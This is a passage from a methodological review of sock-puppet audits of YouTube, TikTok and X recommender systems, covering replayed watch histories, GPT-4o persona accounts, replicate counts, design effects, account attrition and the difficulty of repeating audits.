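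The result held up in several further tests. It was similar when accounts subscribed to the viewer's three most-visited channels, and when the histories came from far-left viewers. To check whether YouTube overreacts to a sudden burst of far-right videos, the researchers also looked at people who had watched two to four of them among the last six videos of the shared phase. The gap grew with the size of the burst. The viewers went on to watch more far-right material, but accounts that followed YouTube's suggestions did not watch as much.

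A fall in an account's partisanship score may partly reflect a fall in how much political content it watches. The scores cover channels of every kind, and a channel about guitars presumably scores close to zero. If a far-right viewer's homepage includes guitar lessons, an account that picks videos from it at random will appear to have become more moderate, even if all the political videos on that homepage are far right.

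### Why both findings can hold

Haroon and colleagues compare profiles with each other, whereas Hosseinmardi and colleagues compare a profile with a person. Invented figures for one far-right viewer show how the same recommendations can be consistent with the results of both comparisons.

| Who chooses the videos | Share of far-right videos watched |
|---|---|
| A script following recommendations, after a centrist history | 5% |
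| A script following recommendations, after the far-right viewer's history | 15% |
| The far-right viewer, with recommendations available | 60% |
| The far-right viewer, if YouTube made no recommendations | 30% |

The far-right history raises the share of far-right videos in a script's viewing from 5% to 15%, so YouTube's recommendations respond to the politics of the history. But 15% is far below the viewer's own share of 60%, so a script that blindly follows the recommendations watches a more moderate mix than the viewer does.

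The claim that YouTube pushes people towards the far right depends on the last row, which neither study measured. In this example, the viewer picks out the few far-right videos that YouTube offers, and recommendations double his far-right viewing from 30% to 60%. Hosseinmardi and colleagues' method would record a preference of 45 points and attribute all of it to him. If he would have watched 80% without recommendations, YouTube really would be moderating his viewing, but their experiment would produce the same numbers.

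This limits their conclusion that recommendations play "if anything, a moderating role". The histories they replayed came from people who had used YouTube with recommendations switched on. The experiment does rule out a simpler story, in which a passive viewer with far-right tastes ends up watching more extreme content than an active one. Measuring the missing row would require real users. Researchers could ask volunteers to install a browser extension that hides recommendations for a randomly chosen half of them, then compare what the two halves watch.

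### Scripts that choose

A script that always takes the first suggestion is easy to program but doesn't behave like most people. In *Accounting for Personalization in Personalization Algorithms*, Schellingerhout, Beraldo and Marx (2023) tested whether the way a profile chooses its videos changes what YouTube recommends. In May 2021 they ran 20 new Google accounts, five for each of four strategies for choosing videos. They played 15 videos on each account and recorded the top 20 homepage recommendations after each video.

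The baseline accounts watched random videos that were not about conspiracy theories. A second group watched random conspiracy videos from a labelled collection. The other two groups began with five closely related conspiracy videos, then chose whichever suggestion a classifier rated most likely to be another conspiracy video. One of these groups chose from the sidebar and the other from the homepage.

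The table shows how many conspiracy videos each group received relative to the baseline. The percentages are estimates calculated from these ratios and the published differences between groups.

| Strategy | Ratio to baseline | Approximate share of homepage |
|---|---|---|
| Videos with no conspiracy theories | 1 | 7% |
| Random conspiracy videos | 3.8 | 25% |
| Conspiracy videos chosen from the sidebar | 4.8 | 32% |
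| Conspiracy videos chosen from the homepage | 6.3 | 42% |

If the pattern is real, an auditor who seeds profiles from a fixed list will underestimate how strongly YouTube responds to someone who accepts its suggestions. But with five accounts per group, the only significant difference among the three conspiracy strategies was between random videos and videos chosen from the homepage. The random accounts may also have had interests that were harder to infer, because they could jump from one theory to another, whereas the homepage accounts started with five videos on similar subjects.

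Pairing each homepage account with a second account would help to separate these explanations. The second account would watch the same videos in the same order, but open them by direct link instead of choosing them from its own homepage. If both accounts received the same recommendations, the videos themselves would explain the effect, whether or not the homepage had suggested them.

As in Pecher and colleagues' TikTok audit, a labelling error could affect both which videos were watched and which recommendations were counted, because the classifiers for the two tasks were trained on the same labelled channels.

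Schellingerhout and colleagues made the accounts less mechanical in two smaller ways. They varied watch time around an average of 55% of each video. When a list contained no likely conspiracy video, the account chose by position, with a probability of 20.6% for the first suggestion, falling to 1.9% for the twentieth. This is a sensible compromise between always taking the first suggestion and choosing at random, because real users also click more often near the top of a list.

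### A preference for anger

In *YouTube Recommendations Reinforce Negative Emotions*, Habib and Nithyanand (2025) gave their profiles emotional preferences. At each of 100 steps, a profile chose the video from the 20 sidebar suggestions whose transcript scored highest for anger, grievance, group identity, negativity or positivity. Control profiles started from the same video and chose at random.

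Two comparisons help to separate the script's effect from the platform's. For every video a profile chose, the researchers collected the suggestions that a signed-out viewer would see beside it, which reflect the current video but not the profile's watch history. At intervals, they also collected each profile's suggestions beside the same fixed set of videos, so that the profiles differed in their watch history but not in the current video. The table gives the results for anger in the three categories of video for which all the comparisons are available.

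| Difference in average anger of suggestions | News | Gaming | Random videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger-seeking profile or control, beside the videos each chose | +138% | +116% | +90% |
| Signed-in profile or signed-out viewer, beside the same angry video | −8% | −9% | −8% |
| Anger-seeking profile or control, beside the same fixed videos | +14% | +6% (not significant) | +7% (not significant) |

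Angry suggestions more than doubled mostly because the script chose an angry video, and YouTube suggests similar videos to anyone who opens it. The first row alone can't show this, but a signed-out viewer, whose preferences YouTube had no record of, received slightly angrier suggestions than the profile did beside the same videos. The profile's history had a much smaller effect, which was visible beside the fixed videos.

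The signed-out suggestions matched the preference significantly better in 14 of the 20 combinations of emotion and category, and significantly worse in only two. A history of emotional choices significantly raised the match beside the fixed videos in nine of 15 combinations, by about 6% to 15%. These results are compatible if YouTube bases its suggestions on both the current video and the history. A history that also contains calmer videos would then dilute the anger in suggestions beside a very angry video, but add some beside a neutral one.

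Another group of profiles chose the video whose transcript had the highest proportion of the letter *h*. Their suggestions contained 20–32% more of it than the controls' did, although the difference was significant in only one of the four categories. YouTube is unlikely to track a preference for the letter *h*, so a script that selects videos by some measure can apparently raise that measure in later suggestions without the platform detecting anything a person would call a preference.

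Habib and Nithyanand's exact figures deserve some caution because their preprint gives conflicting numbers of start videos and has placeholders for some counts. The researchers also added videos to the profiles' histories through an unofficial interface instead of playing them. Still, the comparison with signed-out viewers is useful and easy to make, and almost any audit of YouTube's sidebar could include it.

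### Changing the user while keeping the behaviour

Differences in behaviour also make it hard to study how a platform treats different kinds of people. If older users of X see more political posts than younger ones, X may be responding to their age or to what they read. Morosini and colleagues separated the two by having GPT-4o run accounts that behaved according to the same persona but gave X different personal details.

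They call the rule that turns a post into a reaction the policy, π. Here it consists of GPT-4o and the persona in its prompt. As before, S is what X can see or infer about the user, and Y is an outcome such as the share of toxic posts. The quantity they want to estimate is:

Δ_π(s₁, s₀) = E[Y | S = s₁, π] − E[Y | S = s₀, π]

In words, it is the average outcome for accounts that present themselves as s₁, minus the average for accounts that present themselves as s₀, when both follow the same policy. An ordinary comparison of older and younger users changes the policy as well:

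E[Y | S = s₁, π₁] − E[Y | S = s₀, π₀]

For the persona of a Populist Right man from Indiana, a quarter of the accounts had details that matched the description. Another quarter connected through California, another gave a birth date that made the user 18 to 29, and the last had a woman's name. GPT-4o received the original description for every account. The accounts could still act differently, because X could show them different posts to react to. The estimate therefore includes both X's direct response to the changed detail and everything that followed from that response.

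Morosini and colleagues planned 1,120 accounts, 20 for each combination of persona and condition, but only 826 passed X's verification, and these were active for a median of 12 days. For each kind of post, they subtracted its share of the chronological Following feed from its share of the algorithmic For You feed, then compared this difference across conditions.

Averaged over all personas, the personal details had little effect. Of 18 estimates, two were significant at the 5% level. Presenting an older user raised the difference between feeds in the share of toxic posts by 0.8 percentage points, and a more urban location lowered the difference in the share of polarising posts by 1.6 points. Chance would produce about one such result in 18, and neither remained significant after correcting for the number of tests.

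Morosini and colleagues then estimated a separate effect for each persona and found 26 significant results out of 252, compared with about 13 expected by chance. For each of the six outcomes, a joint test rejected the hypothesis that all the effects were zero. The researchers conclude that X responds to personal details differently for different kinds of user, so the effects cancel out in the average.

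This is possible, but the evidence is thin. Each combination of persona and condition had only about 15 accounts, and such tests can produce too many false positives with groups that small. Shuffling the four conditions among each persona's accounts thousands of times would be more reliable. The experiment also contains an accidental check, because one persona's location "changed" from California to California. The researchers set connections by state, so X should have received the same location either way, and any effect of location for that persona would have to be noise.

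### Do the model's biases cancel?

GPT-4o may not react to posts as a real member of a persona's group would. Morosini and colleagues argue that this does not undermine the comparison between conditions, because any "additive" bias cancels when they subtract one condition from another. Let *b*(s) be the difference that using GPT-4o instead of a real person makes to the outcome when the account presents itself as s. Then:

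effect measured with GPT-4o = effect for real people + *b*(s₁) − *b*(s₀)

The bias cancels if it is additive, meaning the same under both sets of details, but it may not be. Suppose X relies on a user's age only while it has little data on the user's tastes. Someone who reacts to one post in 50 provides little data, so changing the stated age might raise the share of toxic posts by four percentage points. GPT-4o reacted to about 63% of posts, which might provide so much data that the same change raises the share by only half a point. In that case, subtraction would not remove the effect of the extra activity.

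If accounts with the same policy receive different posts when only their stated age differs, X's system has responded to age, no matter how oddly GPT-4o behaves. Whether the biases cancel matters only for applying the size of the effect to real people.

It does not help with comparisons between political groups, because those involve different policies. The table shows how much more common each kind of post was in the For You feed than in the Following feed, as a percentage of its share in the Following feed.

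| Type of post | Share of Following feed | All accounts | Left-leaning personas | Right-leaning personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% | +18.1% | +8.7% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1% (not significant) | −1.4% (not significant) | −17.0% |
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0% (not significant) |
| Polarising | 14.0% | +32.3% | +36.9% | +25.8% |

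The changes look smaller in absolute terms than as relative increases. Right-leaning posts rose from 14.9% of the feed to about 18.4%, and toxic posts from 3.9% to about 5.4%.

Morosini and colleagues write that "left-leaning users are disproportionately exposed to toxic content", but the accounts they observed were run by GPT-4o playing left-leaning users. The model might open the replies to hostile right-wing posts more often than real progressives do, and X might register this as interest. The model's behaviour could then explain part of the large gap in toxic posts between left- and right-leaning accounts. Morosini and colleagues concede that the model's habits may affect the levels of amplification, but they describe the two groups without this caveat. Running the left-leaning personas again without the option to open replies would test this explanation.

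The finding on right-leaning posts is more robust. It was nearly the same for both groups of personas, although they presumably reacted to such posts differently. It was also present on the first day, when X had recorded few reactions. That day, right-leaning posts were 29.8% more common in the For You feed and left-leaning posts 21.7% less common. Over the whole period, the figures moved closer to zero, so the agents' later behaviour does not seem to have created the imbalance.

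The script could still have contributed through the Following feed, whose contents depended on which accounts GPT-4o chose to follow. If the model mostly chose mainstream sources, almost any feed that included posts from unfollowed accounts would have a different political mix. Running some accounts with follow lists taken from real users would show how much this matters.

### How active should a profile be?

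The instruction to react to at least one post in five also affects what the agents represent. Morosini and colleagues added it because an account that never reacts gives X little to learn from. The software sent each post to GPT-4o separately, without any record of earlier reactions, so the model had no way to count how many posts it had ignored. Reacting to most posts would satisfy the rule without counting, which may help explain why the agents reacted about three times as often as required.

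Activity was almost equal across conditions, between 62.5% and 63.7%, so the instruction cannot explain differences between them. But it excludes people who scroll for an hour without touching anything. To test whether this matters, researchers could give matched groups of accounts different minimums, such as one reaction in five posts, one in 50 and none. They could also give the model a record of its recent actions so that it could follow the rule.

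Using language models only partly addresses the objection that profiles are unrealistic. A model can respond to the content of a post it has never seen, which fixed keyword rules do badly. But with so little randomness in GPT-4o's settings, accounts with the same persona should behave far more alike than real people who share an age, a home state and a political label. Morosini and colleagues reply that their method requires a fixed policy and enough realism to trigger personalisation, not a faithful imitation of people. That is a good defence of comparing conditions, but it gives no reason to treat a persona's feed as typical of the group the persona represents.

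### Comparing profiles with real feeds

In a study of real accounts by Brown, Bisbee and colleagues, Republican participants received more conservative recommendations than others only when they chose videos freely. A profile that always takes the first suggestion may therefore underestimate what a partisan user sees, while one that always picks the angriest video may overestimate it.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues came closer to reproducing individual users by replaying their histories. But the panel data did not include what YouTube had offered those people, so the experiment cannot show whether a profile's homepage resembled that of the person whose history it replayed.

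In a direct test, researchers would ask volunteers to export their watch histories and save their homepages at agreed times. They would replay the most recent part of each history on two new accounts and save both accounts' homepages at the same moment as the volunteer's. The difference between the two new accounts' homepages would measure noise. If the volunteer's homepage differed from theirs by much more than that, the replay would be missing something YouTube uses, such as older viewing, searches or subscriptions. The researchers could then add these to the replay one at a time to see which removed the extra difference.

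## How much a limited set of accounts can show

Researchers need several profiles that they treat alike to tell an effect from noise, but platforms make it hard to run many. For their TikTok audit, Pecher and colleagues rented 100 American internet addresses and matched each account's language and time zone to its address. The first login still caused the most trouble. It often took several attempts, TikTok banned some accounts immediately, and the researchers sometimes had to take over from the software. Each account then needed up to an hour a day on servers that could run only 16 at once. The researchers also had an ethical reason to keep the number of accounts low, because every view and like from a fake account adds to a video's public totals.

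Morosini and colleagues had similar problems on X. They registered their accounts gradually, gave each an address in its assigned location, and wrote software to answer X's requests for email verification. Using browsers that keep only cookies avoids most of this work, which is how Haroon and colleagues reached 100,000 profiles on YouTube.

| Audit | Profiles | Profiles treated alike |
|---|---|---|
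| Papadamou and colleagues, main audit | 3 accounts and a browser with no history | 1 |
| Pecher and colleagues | 68 accounts | 4 for each topic and stance |
| Morosini and colleagues | 1,120 accounts planned, 826 verified | 20 planned for each persona and condition, about 15 verified |
| Haroon and colleagues | 100,000 browsers | thousands for each slant bin |

Papadamou and colleagues loaded each homepage 50 times, but this shows only how much one account's homepage varies. Another account with the same history might have had a different homepage every time. Haroon and colleagues had so many profiles that even tiny differences were statistically significant, so the size of an effect matters more in their audit than its p-value. A large number of profiles also can't correct a mistake that they all share, such as watching each video too briefly.

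### What 4,000 videos are worth

Four accounts can collect thousands of recommendations, but recommendations to the same account are not independent observations. For example, an account might happen to see a political video in its first minute and like it. TikTok then shows it more political videos, the account likes those too, and the first video ends up influencing hundreds of later recommendations. The platform may also have put the account into a trial of a new feature that affects everything it receives.

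Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview many people in a few villages. They correct for it with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of videos per account. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how much more alike two videos from the same account are than two videos from different accounts with the same training. ρ is 0 if they are no more alike and 1 if every account receives only one kind of video. Dividing the total number of videos by the design effect gives the number of independent videos that would carry the same information.

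If four accounts have 1,000 videos each and ρ is 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 999 × 0.05, or 50.95, so the 4,000 videos carry about as much information as 79 independent ones. This estimate depends heavily on ρ.

| ρ | Design effect | Independent videos |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4,000 |
| 0.01 | 11 | 364 |
| 0.05 | 51 | 79 |
| 0.2 | 201 | 20 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 4 |

If 10% of the videos in this example are political, an auditor who treated all 4,000 as independent would report a margin of error of about 0.9 percentage points. With 79 independent videos, the margin is 6.6 points. Even 6.6 points is optimistic, because four accounts are too few to show reliably how much accounts vary.

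Running the accounts for longer hardly helps. With 10,000 videos each, the four accounts would still be worth only 80 independent videos, the most they can provide at this value of ρ. Eight accounts with 500 videos each, the same total of 4,000, would be worth 154.

The value 0.05 is an assumption for this example. Auditors can estimate ρ by running a group of identical profiles and calculating the share of political videos in each feed. If the videos were independent and 10% were political, the shares would have a standard deviation of about 0.95 percentage points across accounts with 1,000 videos each. If the observed standard deviation were 6.8 points, the design effect would be (6.8/0.95)², or about 51, and solving the formula for ρ would give 0.05.

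Estimating how much results vary between accounts takes more than a handful of profiles. With four, the true standard deviation could plausibly be 0.6 to 3.7 times the measured one. With 20, the range narrows to 0.8 to 1.5 times. Auditors also need a separate estimate for each outcome and surface, since accounts may receive similar amounts of politics but very different amounts of conspiracy material.

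An estimate of ρ from a small trial can help auditors decide how to spend a limited budget. If setting up and seeding an account costs C and collecting one more video costs c, the most efficient number of videos per account is:

m = √[(C / c) × (1 − ρ) / ρ]

If setting up an account takes as many resources as collecting 200 videos, and the correlation between videos from the same account (ρ) is 0.05, the best number of videos to collect per account is about 62. Most audits collect far more. They may need to if they are studying how a feed changes over two weeks, but an auditor who only wants to compare feeds just after seeding would do better to collect fewer videos from more accounts.

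### Which unit did the researchers test?

Pecher and colleagues used the Mann-Whitney test, which checks whether the values in one sample tend to rank above those in another. They don't state what counted as one value. Their charts add up the videos that accounts with the same interest received in each half-hour, giving 30 totals over 15 days. For the left-leaning accounts, they report that matching videos outnumbered opposing ones with a p-value of 9.8 × 10⁻³⁶. An exact test of two sets of 30 values cannot give a p-value below about 10⁻¹⁷, even if every value in one set exceeds every value in the other. They therefore probably tested smaller units, such as each account's half-hours or individual videos.

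Only four accounts had that history. Each received both left- and right-leaning videos, so the obvious comparison is between the number of each within the same account. Even if all four received more left-leaning videos, a test that counts only the direction of the difference would give a p-value of 0.125. The same limit applies to the four accounts that had watched both sides, for which Pecher and colleagues report a p-value of 2.1 × 10⁻²².

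These findings may well be right. Left-leaning videos made up 85–90% of the political videos for the accounts that had watched both sides, and if all four accounts had shares like that, chance would be an unlikely explanation. A t-test on the four shares could detect this because it uses the size of the difference, though it assumes that the shares follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution across accounts. The researchers offer their anonymised data on request, so others could repeat the analysis account by account.

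When a rank test compares two separate groups of accounts, the number of accounts limits how small the p-value can be. The p-value is lowest when every account in one group ranks above every account in the other. The last column shows how many tests researchers could run while keeping the overall chance of a false alarm below 5%, using the Bonferroni correction, which divides 5% by the number of tests.

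| Accounts in each group | Smallest two-sided p-value | Tests allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.029 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.008 | 6 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 23 |
| 8 | 0.00016 | 321 |

With four accounts on each side of a topic, an audit can support one test of whether the two sides are treated differently. Pecher and colleagues had eight combinations of topic and stance, which form 28 pairs. Testing every pair at the 5% level would produce an average of 1.4 false positives even if TikTok treated all eight combinations alike. Comparisons between whole topics are more reliable, because each topic had eight accounts and the topics form only six pairs. If every politics account received more matching videos than every climate account, as the totals of 5,117 and 6 suggest, the p-value would be 0.00016.

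Morosini and colleagues handle this problem more carefully by using different units for different questions. They treat all the days from one account as a cluster when estimating the effects of age, name and location, which varied between accounts. Political views varied only between personas, so they resample whole personas to calculate margins of error for the differences between X's two feeds.

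Each resample draws 14 personas at random from the original 14, allowing repeats, and includes all the accounts for each persona drawn. One resample might include the man from Indiana three times and leave out the man from Alabama. The researchers recalculate the result for each resample, and the spread of the results gives the margin of error. More accounts with the same personas would reduce the noise in each persona's average but could not show what a fifteenth persona would have received.

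Posts from accounts with large followings were 3.4% more common in X's algorithmic feed than in its chronological one, with a 95% interval from −6.1% to +16.7%. The interval is wide because the personas differ so much. Such posts were 11.0% less common for left-leaning personas and 38.4% more common for right-leaning ones. The average therefore fits neither group well, and it depends heavily on how many of each a resample of personas contains. Resampling individual posts instead would have given a much narrower interval.

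Intervals calculated this way tend to be somewhat too narrow when there are as few as 14 clusters. The problem is worse for the separate estimates for left- and right-leaning personas, which each use fewer than 14.

Morosini and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons with the Benjamini–Hochberg method. It limits the expected proportion of false alarms among significant results, so it is less strict than Bonferroni's method. In their comparison of the two feeds, every significant result remained significant after the correction except the difference between left- and right-leaning personas in political posts, which had already been borderline.

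### Replicates and shared accidents

Averaging over replicates, which are profiles that researchers treat identically, reduces the influence of chance events in single accounts, but not of anything that affects all of them. Pecher and colleagues stored GPT-4.1's decisions about videos and reused them across accounts. If a decision was wrong, every account with the same interest could repeat it, and adding accounts would not average out the error.

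News also affects all accounts at once. Accounts on both sides of US politics received bursts of political videos at the same times, with counts reaching 400 to 500. Running the groups at the same time protected the comparison between them, because both were exposed to the same events. But using 40 accounts instead of four would not have helped the researchers judge whether that fortnight was typical. They would need to repeat the audit at different times. Ibrahim and colleagues' weekly groups of new accounts make this possible, because each week provides a separate comparison.

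Synchronising accounts is harder when the servers can run only a few at a time. The servers had room for 16 at once, so the 64 accounts that Pecher and colleagues ran in September 2025 needed at least four shifts a day. If an auditor ran all the climate accounts in the morning and all the politics accounts in the evening, the time of day could explain a difference between them. Each shift should therefore contain accounts from every group. Assigning internet addresses to groups at random similarly prevents one group from getting the addresses that the platform trusts least.

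*Recommending toxicity summary report*, published by Dublin City University, describes an audit that used ten new phones to study what TikTok and YouTube Shorts recommend to boys and young men. Each platform had five phones and five types of account, which left one account per type on each platform and hardly any room for replicates. If a 16-year-old's account received more misogynistic videos than an 18-year-old's, the difference might be due to age, the phone or chance events early in the feed.

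### Six accounts posing as 13-year-old boys

In December 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Harm, a campaign group formerly called the Center for Countering Digital Hate, published The Looks Trap, an audit of TikTok. It concerned looksmaxxing, a trend in which young men try to change their appearance drastically, sometimes by starving themselves, taking unregulated drugs or striking the bones of their faces. According to Faisal (2026), in *TikTok Pushed Looksmaxxing and Self-Harm Videos*, the researchers opened six accounts across Ireland, the UK and the US, registering the user of each one as a boy aged 13. They scrolled for two hours on each account and received 6,781 posts in total.

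The group judged that one in four posts in the second hour broke TikTok's rules, about one every 29 seconds. Five of the six accounts received at least one post about suicide or self-harm, and towards the end three received so many that the researchers described them as being in a rabbit hole.

TikTok disputed the findings. A spokesperson, Mahsau Cullinane, said real teenagers do not usually behave as these accounts did, and pointed to the safety features on teenagers' accounts. The company also objected that six simulated accounts could not represent every teenager's experience.

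If the records are genuine and the group classified the posts correctly, TikTok recommended self-harm videos to accounts with a stated age of 13. The audit used six accounts, but one would have been enough to show that this can happen, and neither of TikTok's objections counts against that finding. It matters in practice because the company's rules prohibit such videos.

Six accounts can't show with any precision how often this happens. Even if they were a random sample of all accounts that behave in this way, three out of six would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 12% to 88%. The rate among real 13-year-old boys also depends on how many of them behave like the accounts, and on what happens to those who don't. The audit has no data on either, so TikTok's objections are fair when people treat the results as an estimate of what teenagers see. TikTok could calculate the rate from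 its own records.

A small audit that finds nothing is much less informative. If none of the six accounts had received a self-harm video, the true rate among similar accounts could still have been as high as 39%. An auditor would need 299 accounts to have a 95% chance of seeing something that happens to one account in 100.

The most widely repeated figures come from the fastest accounts. According to *Protect Kids from Online Harm*, a campaign page by the Center for Countering Digital Harm, one account received harmful looksmaxxing material within eight minutes and another received suicide or self-harm material within five. The fastest time tends to fall as researchers add accounts, even if the platform's behaviour stays the same. For example, if the first harmful video takes an hour on average and is equally likely to arrive at any moment, the fastest of six accounts will receive one after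 about ten minutes, and the fastest of 60 after about one. The median time across all six accounts would be more informative.

The 29-second figure depends on how fast the accounts scrolled. They went through a post roughly every six seconds, so a boy who watched each post for twice as long would encounter harmful posts about half as often, provided his feed contained the same mix. Center for Countering Digital Hate's *TikTok bombards teens with self harm and eating disorder content within minutes* (2022) gave an interval of 39 seconds for earlier accounts posing as 13-year-olds, but the two audits differed in their subjects and in the countries they covered, so the shorter interval doesn't show that TikTok has become worse.

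Recommendations about suicide and self-harm were 19 times as common in the second hour as in the first, but the accounts' behaviour had changed too. Pixel Magazine's *TikTok afoga falsos teens em vídeos de looksmaxxing e autoagressão* (2026) reports that the accounts paused on and liked four kinds of video: ordinary workouts, general looksmaxxing, harmful practices, and suicide and self-harm. According to the group's campaign page, the increase came after researchers "simulated worsening body anxiety". Some of the increase is therefore TikTok's response to an account that had begun to like such videos. That is still troubling in a feed for a 13-year-old, but it is different from leading a boy who likes workout videos towards self-harm.

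A control group would separate the two. Half the accounts would keep liking only workout videos in the second hour while the other half moved on to more harmful ones. Six accounts are too few, since a rank test of three against three cannot give a p-value below 0.1. Eight in each group would be enough if the difference were large. Another eight accounts registered as adults would show whether TikTok's protections for teenagers make a difference. Pecher and colleagues cite a 2025 audit by Xue, Corso and colleagues that found no difference in exposure to harmful content between young people's and adults' accounts.

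### Accounts that disappear

Audits usually end with fewer accounts than they started with. Ibrahim and colleagues lost 43% of their runs, and about 26% of the accounts that Morosini and colleagues planned never passed X's verification. Platforms are unlikely to remove accounts at random, so losing accounts may bias the results as well as make them less precise.

Suppose an auditor trains 20 conservative and 20 liberal accounts, and the platform treats both groups alike. In each group, ten accounts get a feed that is 30% political and ten get one that is 10% political, so both groups average 20%. The platform's bot detection then removes eight of the conservative accounts with 30% political feeds. The remaining 12 conservative accounts average 13%, and the auditor concludes that the platform shows conservatives less politics.

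This problem can occur even when both groups lose the same share of accounts. If the platform also removed the eight liberal accounts with the least political feeds, each group would have lost 40% of its accounts, but the averages would be 13% and 27%. Auditors therefore need to know which accounts disappeared as well as how many.

Morosini and colleagues report no evidence that account losses differed between their conditions, which matters because X might verify some names, ages or locations more readily than others. But this finding doesn't cover the comparison between left- and right-leaning personas. If X locked accounts that opened many replies to hostile posts, and one side's personas did this more often, the accounts left on that side would be those that opened fewer such replies.

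An audit can also lose a whole group of accounts, as when TikTok removed the accounts with no interests that Baumann and colleagues had planned to use as controls. Replacing lost accounts maintains the sample size, but a replacement starts later and may follow a different path. Pecher and colleagues write in their main text that TikTok banned none of the accounts in their study, but their appendix mentions sporadic bans and describes one account that TikTok banned after the first day because its internet address appeared to be outside the United States. They quickly replaced it. One replacement matters little to the audit as a whole, which used 68 accounts, but it provides a quarter of the evidence for one side of one topic.

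Auditors can check for bias by comparing the early feeds of accounts that later disappeared with those of accounts that survived. If the feeds were already different, the survivors do not represent the original group. For accounts that never produced any data, auditors can only calculate limits. If 15 of 20 accounts survive and nine of them receive conspiracy videos, the rate among the survivors is 60%. The rate for all 20 could be as low as 45% if none of the missing five would have received such videos, or as high as 70% if all five would have.

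## Whether an audit can be repeated

A regulator that tells a platform to change its recommender has to repeat the audit later to check whether the change happened. Mosnar and colleagues tried to repeat two earlier TikTok audits, mainly the one by Boeker and Urman but also the one by Vombatkere and colleagues. This took them five months and roughly nine person-months of work. They ran their accounts in early 2025, more than three and a half years after Boeker and Urman ran theirs.

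Much of the effort in repeating the earlier audits went into working out what the researchers had done. Boeker and Urman's published code lacked essential parts, such as a description of the database, and the link to Vombatkere and colleagues' code no longer worked. The papers did not always specify how long an account should watch a video, and in places they contradicted the code. Some earlier accounts had watched videos of interest for a smaller share of their length than other videos, so copying the method exactly would have repeated this mistake.

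TikTok had also changed. About one item in four was now an advertisement and one in 20 a livestream, far more than before. Boeker and Urman's accounts had looked for videos about a sports event held in the year of their audit, which TikTok was unlikely to recommend in 2025. TikTok also changed the structure of its web pages several times during the new audit, and each change could break the software that read them. Mosnar and colleagues therefore had to rewrite the code, replace the list of interests and correct the watch times. Any of these changes could have altered the results.

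### How alike two identical accounts' feeds are

To measure noise, Mosnar and colleagues ran two accounts at the same time with identical behaviour. They compared every video in one feed with every video in the other, using the Jaccard index on their hashtags. The average similarity was 10%, and it fell as the accounts watched more. Across all the control accounts with the same set-up, similarity averaged 11% but ranged from 2% to 28%. They report 35% for Boeker and Urman's audit and conclude that TikTok's recommendations have become much more diverse.

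That conclusion is shaky because the two audits may not have measured the same thing. Boeker and Urman found that about 70% of posts differed between the feeds of identical accounts, which leaves about 30% in common. Hashtag similarity averaged over all pairs of videos would be much lower. If two accounts received the same 250 videos, and no two videos had a hashtag in common, the feeds would share 100% of their posts but have an average hashtag similarity of only 0.4%. Mosnar and colleagues also report a similarity of 25–38% between control accounts in their location experiment, without explaining why it is so much higher than 11%.

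An auditor can't safely reuse an old audit's threshold for when personalisation begins. Suppose identical accounts once had feeds that were 35% similar, and an auditor decided that personalisation had begun when similarity fell below 25%. If identical accounts are now only 10% similar, every pair will fall below that threshold before either account has shown any interest.

Running new controls prevents this false alarm, but the extra noise still makes personalisation harder to detect. If training an account reduces similarity by a fifth, it falls by seven percentage points from 35% but by only two from 10%. Detecting the smaller fall would take about 12 times as many pairs of accounts, assuming that pairs vary as much as before. With only the original number of pairs, personalisation would appear to start later.

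The share of videos on a topic can be fairly repeatable even when the individual videos are not. Kaplan and colleagues gave four TikTok accounts the same viewing history as a fifth, then compared the next 200 videos each received. The share of cooking videos did not differ significantly among the five accounts, and was considerably higher than in three accounts with no history. But with 200 videos per account and a share of around 30%, two accounts could differ by nearly 12 percentage points and the difference would still not be significant at the 99% level used in the study.

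They also ran a longer experiment five times on each of three topics. Accounts that had been interested in a topic skipped it for 200 videos, and then some of them started watching it again. In all five runs for cooking, the accounts that resumed watching received significantly more of the topic than those that kept skipping it. The same happened in four of the five runs for fitness but only two for sports betting. If the true rate for sports betting is 40%, two teams that each ran the experiment once would disagree 48% of the time, even if TikTok and their methods were the same.

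### How the measure changes the result

In Mosnar and colleagues' audit, location had a much larger effect on the strict measure of hashtag similarity than on the looser one, which needs only a single full or partial match. A video tagged "cat" and one tagged "cutecat" are 0% similar by the strict measure and 100% similar by the looser one. The Ukrainian account stood out even on the looser measure, possibly because many of its hashtags were not in the Latin alphabet. An auditor who relied on either measure could mistake different spellings for different subjects.

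The apparently strong effect of random liking and following on popularity is also doubtful. It is based on average views falling by 67%, compared with 18% for the controls. But for accounts that liked videos by hashtag or creator, average views fell by 64%, compared with 66% for their controls.

The controls in both comparisons watched every video in full without liking or following, yet their average views fell by 18% in one set and by 66% in the other. This 48-point gap between identically treated groups is almost as large as the 49 points that separate the random likers and followers from their controls, so noise could explain the whole effect.

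Mosnar and colleagues repeated four of their experiments with new accounts, found no significant differences and concluded that their method was robust. But each experiment used only two pairs of accounts, so the comparison would miss all but very large differences.

### When a platform treats test accounts differently

A platform can distort an audit without banning any accounts. It might personalise a suspicious account's feed less or ignore its likes without telling the user. To the auditor, this would look like a recommender that does not respond to the account's behaviour.

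TikTok banned five of Mosnar and colleagues' accounts towards the end of the audit and another 15 after it ended. The published design has 21 pairs, or 42 accounts, so these bans would amount to nearly half of them. In Italy, TikTok banned accounts so quickly that the researchers could not run the audit.

The 15 later bans are a more serious problem for the results than the five earlier ones. TikTok may have suspected those accounts while they were still collecting recommendations, or only afterwards. Most were from experiments in which accounts only watched videos, so any special treatment of suspected accounts would have affected some experiments more than others. TikTok also flagged the German account as suspicious, and the account could not complete its four runs. Its feed was unusually similar to the American ones, which Mosnar and colleagues suggest may be because it saw fewer videos.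 Without a record of the interruption, the similarity would have looked like a finding about Germany.

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, users can ask a company for the data it holds about them. Mosnar and colleagues did this for their accounts and found that TikTok's watch histories matched their own records almost exactly, but the likes and follows were missing for most accounts.

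This was probably not a response to automation, because ordinary accounts used only through the website had the same gap, while likes and follows made in the mobile app were recorded as expected. Pecher and colleagues also used the website, so TikTok's recommender may never have received the likes their accounts gave to matching videos. If so, watching alone might explain their results.

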